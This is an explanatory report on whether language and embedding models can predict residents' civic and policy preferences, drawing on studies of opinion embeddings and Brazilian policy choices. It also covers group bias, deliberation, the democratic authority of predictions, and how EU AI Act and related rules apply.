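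To make wording and stance conflict, the researchers had a language model write opinions on 2,000 social and political issues, then had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion in two ways. One version kept the stance but changed the words, and the other reversed the stance but kept most of the words. The researchers trained embedding models with the Bradley–Terry loss to place each opinion closer to the version that agreed with it. They also tried leaving the original embeddings unchanged and using participants' votes on a topic to learn which parts of the embeddings mattered.

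They tested both methods on 11 online consultations with 1,462 participants, on subjects including abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. Given two statements, a model passed if it placed a participant's own text closer to the one that participant had rated higher. A harder test used 875 sets of reworded statements like those in the example.

| Version of the same embedding model | Participants' real ratings | Reworded statements |
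|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Trained on rewritten opinions | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Adjusted using votes on the same topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |

Other standard models did much worse on the reworded statements. One was correct on 59.2% of real ratings but only 6.3% of the reworded statements, so it nearly always matched people with the opposite of their own opinion.

GPT-4o wrote the reworded statements for both training and testing, so the jump from 48.3% to 80.0% may partly reflect GPT-4o's writing style. The result for the version adjusted with votes is more convincing, because that version was not trained on reworded statements. Accuracy on real ratings rose on average but fell on some subjects. On universal basic income, training on rewritten opinions lowered it from 69.2% to 61.9%, so the town would need to check each subject separately.

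The votes helped far more than the rewritten opinions, and about 50 comparisons on a topic were enough to overtake them. This is encouraging for a town that can collect its own judgments. But this version was tested on new people judging the same topics, so it may have succeeded partly by learning which statements almost everyone likes. The study also used no consumer choices, so it is evidence about how to learn civic preferences directly, not about transfer.

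### Predicting Brazilians' policy choices

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tried to predict choices between actual policies. They used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made between pairs of proposals on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro.

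The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, describing each person by facts such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation, and then had the models predict the other half's choices. Llama 2 was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%. The reported margins of error, about 0.14 percentage points, look too small. With roughly 4,400 test choices, chance alone would give a margin of about 1.3 points, and the true margin is larger because each person made about 33 of those choices. Even so, the models clearly did better than guessing.

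Their main baseline was a bundle rule, which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants compared one of Lula's proposals with one from outside his programme, the rule predicted 71% of choices correctly, and every language model predicted at least 80%. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, for which the bundle rule makes no prediction.

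So the models learned more than party loyalty, but they may not have learned much about individuals. They were trained on other people's choices between the same proposals, so they could do fairly well by predicting the more popular proposal for everyone. The main comparisons don't include a baseline that does this. The town should include one alongside its demographic baseline, because a model that predicts the same choice for every resident can't be used to learn what a particular resident wants.

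Predicting what is popular can still help to estimate the views of a whole group. Gudiño and colleagues gave each proposal a win rate:

Wᵢ = (times people chose proposal i) / (times people compared i with another proposal)

The researchers then measured how well a small sample could reproduce the proposals' win rates among all 267 people. Answers from 5% of them, or 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation. A sample that small would have included only about 13 comparisons of each proposal on average, so luck had a large effect. Adding a language model's predictions for about 50 more people raised the figure to about 75%. The predictions helped less with larger samples, adding 7 to 10 points when a quarter of the participants had answered. The researchers tested the samples only against this group of volunteers and make no claim about Brazilians in general.

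*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis (2026), includes the same study with the same six models and presents accurate prediction as a requirement for an AI agent to extend a citizen's participation. The models are a long way from that. In the main test, they were given none of a person's own earlier choices, so they weren't digital twins in the usual sense. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) likewise notes that the work is far from creating digital twins for political representation.

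### Who does the model get wrong?

All six models in the Brazilian study predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. These gaps remained after the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so collecting more data from under-represented groups may not be enough to close them.

A good average can obscure differences like these. Suppose the town's new model correctly predicts 70% of choices in a sample of 700 homeowners and 300 renters. It could be right 76% of the time for homeowners but only 56% for renters. If staff used its predictions to choose 30 ideas, the list would reflect homeowners' wishes much better than renters'.

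The overall sample may be too small to reveal such problems. With only 100 people from a group, the model's accuracy for that group has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The town may need to survey extra people from small groups, then reduce their weight when it calculates results for everyone. It should also show the model each pair of proposals in both orders, because the order can change the prediction. In some cases in the Brazilian study, the models predicted the same choice in both orders less than 70% of the time.

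### Opinions before and after discussion

The town's survey measures what residents think when asked without warning. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) contrasts ordinary polls, which collect such "raw" opinions, with deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a representative group answers questions, learns about the subject, discusses it in small groups and then answers again.

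The town could invite some of its sample to discuss the ideas, then compare the model's predictions with their answers afterwards. Suppose the model was right about 70% of choices before the discussion, and 20% of people then switched to the other idea in their pair. If the model had predicted the switchers' first choices as accurately as everyone else's, its accuracy would fall to 62%. It could fall further if the discussion mostly changed the minds of people whose first choices were easy to predict.

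Some people would have changed their answers even without the discussion, as participants in the kidney studies did. A second group should therefore answer twice without meeting, to show how much of the change the discussion caused.

The later answers aren't necessarily correct. People may give in to group pressure, and the organisers choose the experts and the reading material. Revel and Pénigaud also point out that a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think under better conditions, which most of the public has not experienced. If predictions match people's first answers but not their later ones, the town has to decide which answers to follow and should tell residents its choice.

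### Would an accurate prediction have a voter's authority?

If a model passed all these tests and could predict nearly every resident's considered vote, the town might wonder why it should hold a vote at all. Lazar and Manuali (2024) consider this possibility in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* and still oppose letting language models replace democratic decisions.

Only a signature binds someone to a contract, even if a model reliably predicts that they will sign. Voting similarly authorises some people to use power over others, and it gives each citizen an equal share of control over those in power. It also gives the losers a reason to accept the result, since anyone can understand a majority count. Lazar and Manuali argue that people who lose to an opaque system have no comparable reason.

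Revel and Pénigaud add that voters decide for themselves how to express their preferences, whereas an AI system infers how much weight to give their words in ways they can't check. If it misjudges them, nobody can hold it responsible as they could an elected official. Deferring to a system because it is supposedly wiser would also leave citizens with little standing to challenge it.

The objection is also that a model that extrapolates from people's earlier answers treats their preferences as fixed. Lazar and Manuali think people should have the chance to change their minds by meeting those who disagree with them, and that taking part in politics is valuable in itself. Even perfect predictions of today's votes would not give people that chance or involve them in politics.

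The argument about opaque decisions is weaker if people choose their own agents. A resident could read how her agent planned to vote, change anything she disagreed with and approve the rest. The town could then count the votes in the usual way. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent people badly and that agents might represent them more faithfully, so they think the experiment is worth running. But if most residents stopped reading what they approved, the town would again be counting the agents' predictions of how residents would vote.

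It is unclear whether the public would accept such agents. Gudiño and colleagues cite a study in which over 60% of people would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in policy decisions and politicians the rest. A candidate who promised an "AI mayor" for Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018, but an AI mayor campaign there received only 516 in 2022. Those campaigns proposed one system to govern everyone, which is different from giving each voter an agent.

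### Using predictions without letting them decide

The main reply to the authority objection is that a prediction can be useful without counting as a vote. Revel and Pénigaud compare summaries of public opinion to a compass, which helps people choose a direction but doesn't fix the route. Lazar and Manuali want to keep language models out of formal decisions but think the models could help people find information, understand public debates and choose what appears in their feeds. Ranking by stated preference would be one such use. Blair and colleagues think their embeddings could help find missing viewpoints and form balanced discussion groups, but warn against basing binding decisions on them.

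Advice can be nearly as powerful as a decision. If staff look only at the 30 ideas a model recommends, residents will never vote on the rest. Revel and Pénigaud also worry that leaders could use such tools to justify what they already wanted to do.

The town could limit the model's influence by using it only to group similar ideas, so that staff don't estimate the cost of the same cycle path five times. It could publish all 300 ideas and let residents add any of them to the shortlist by petition. If it used predictions to choose some of the 30 shortlisted ideas, it could pick the others at random. Ideas that the model undervalued would then have a chance of being shortlisted, and residents' votes on them would show how often the model was wrong. The town should also repeat the test each year, because people's preferences and the ideas will change.

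### Which uses do EU rules cover?

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote in one. These rules do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules for this category are now due to apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

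Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider (European Commission, *Article 25*). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that other companies, as well as the original developer, can make these changes. So a firm that turned a shopping recommender into an app for choosing a political party would become responsible for it. The Act also requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its intended purpose, which would be hard to show with shopping records alone.

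How far this reaches depends on what counts as intending to influence voters. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) says it planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Under the draft, a system is high-risk on this ground only if it is specifically intended to influence voters and people are directly exposed to its output. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that having a person check the results does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

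Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their systems could harm civic discourse or elections, and reduce the risks they find. They must also offer a version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The Act doesn't set a standard for how well a ranking must match what people want.

Since October 2025, the EU's regulation on political advertising has allowed advertisers to target online political advertisements only with personal data collected from the person concerned, who must have explicitly consented to this use. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or health. A campaign therefore can't buy people's shopping histories and use them to target advertisements online. Using a model to predict people's party from their purchases would probably break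 the profiling ban too, because a predicted party is information about political opinions.

The table combines these laws with the examples on the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page.

| Use of a model | High-risk under the AI Act? | Other specific EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a party based on a voter's answers | Yes | |
| Targeting online political advertisements | Yes | Limits on personal data and profiling |
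| A chatbot that a party uses to persuade voters | Yes | |
| Ranking a general feed that includes politics | No | Risk assessment, for very large platforms only |
| Drafting campaign messages for a party to review and deliver | No | |
| Predicting which past donors will give again | No | |
| Sorting ideas for a town's budget | Probably not, without an election or referendum | |

General data protection law still applies when any of these systems uses personal data. But a smaller social network could rank political news with a model trained on entertainment and have no specific duty to test whether the model transfers to politics. A party could also train a language model to win votes, as El and Zou did, and stay outside the high-risk category if party staff reviewed and delivered the model's speeches.

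European Partnership for Democracy asks the Commission to cover systems that analyse voters when the results feed directly into attempts to influence those voters. As drafted, the guidelines might not cover a campaign that used shopping data to choose which doors its volunteers knock on, because voters would never see the model's output. The limits on targeting online advertisements wouldn't apply to such canvassing either. General chatbots are outside the category if they have sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, and the organisation wants the draft to be clearer about what happens when a chatbot without such safeguards tells someone how to vote.
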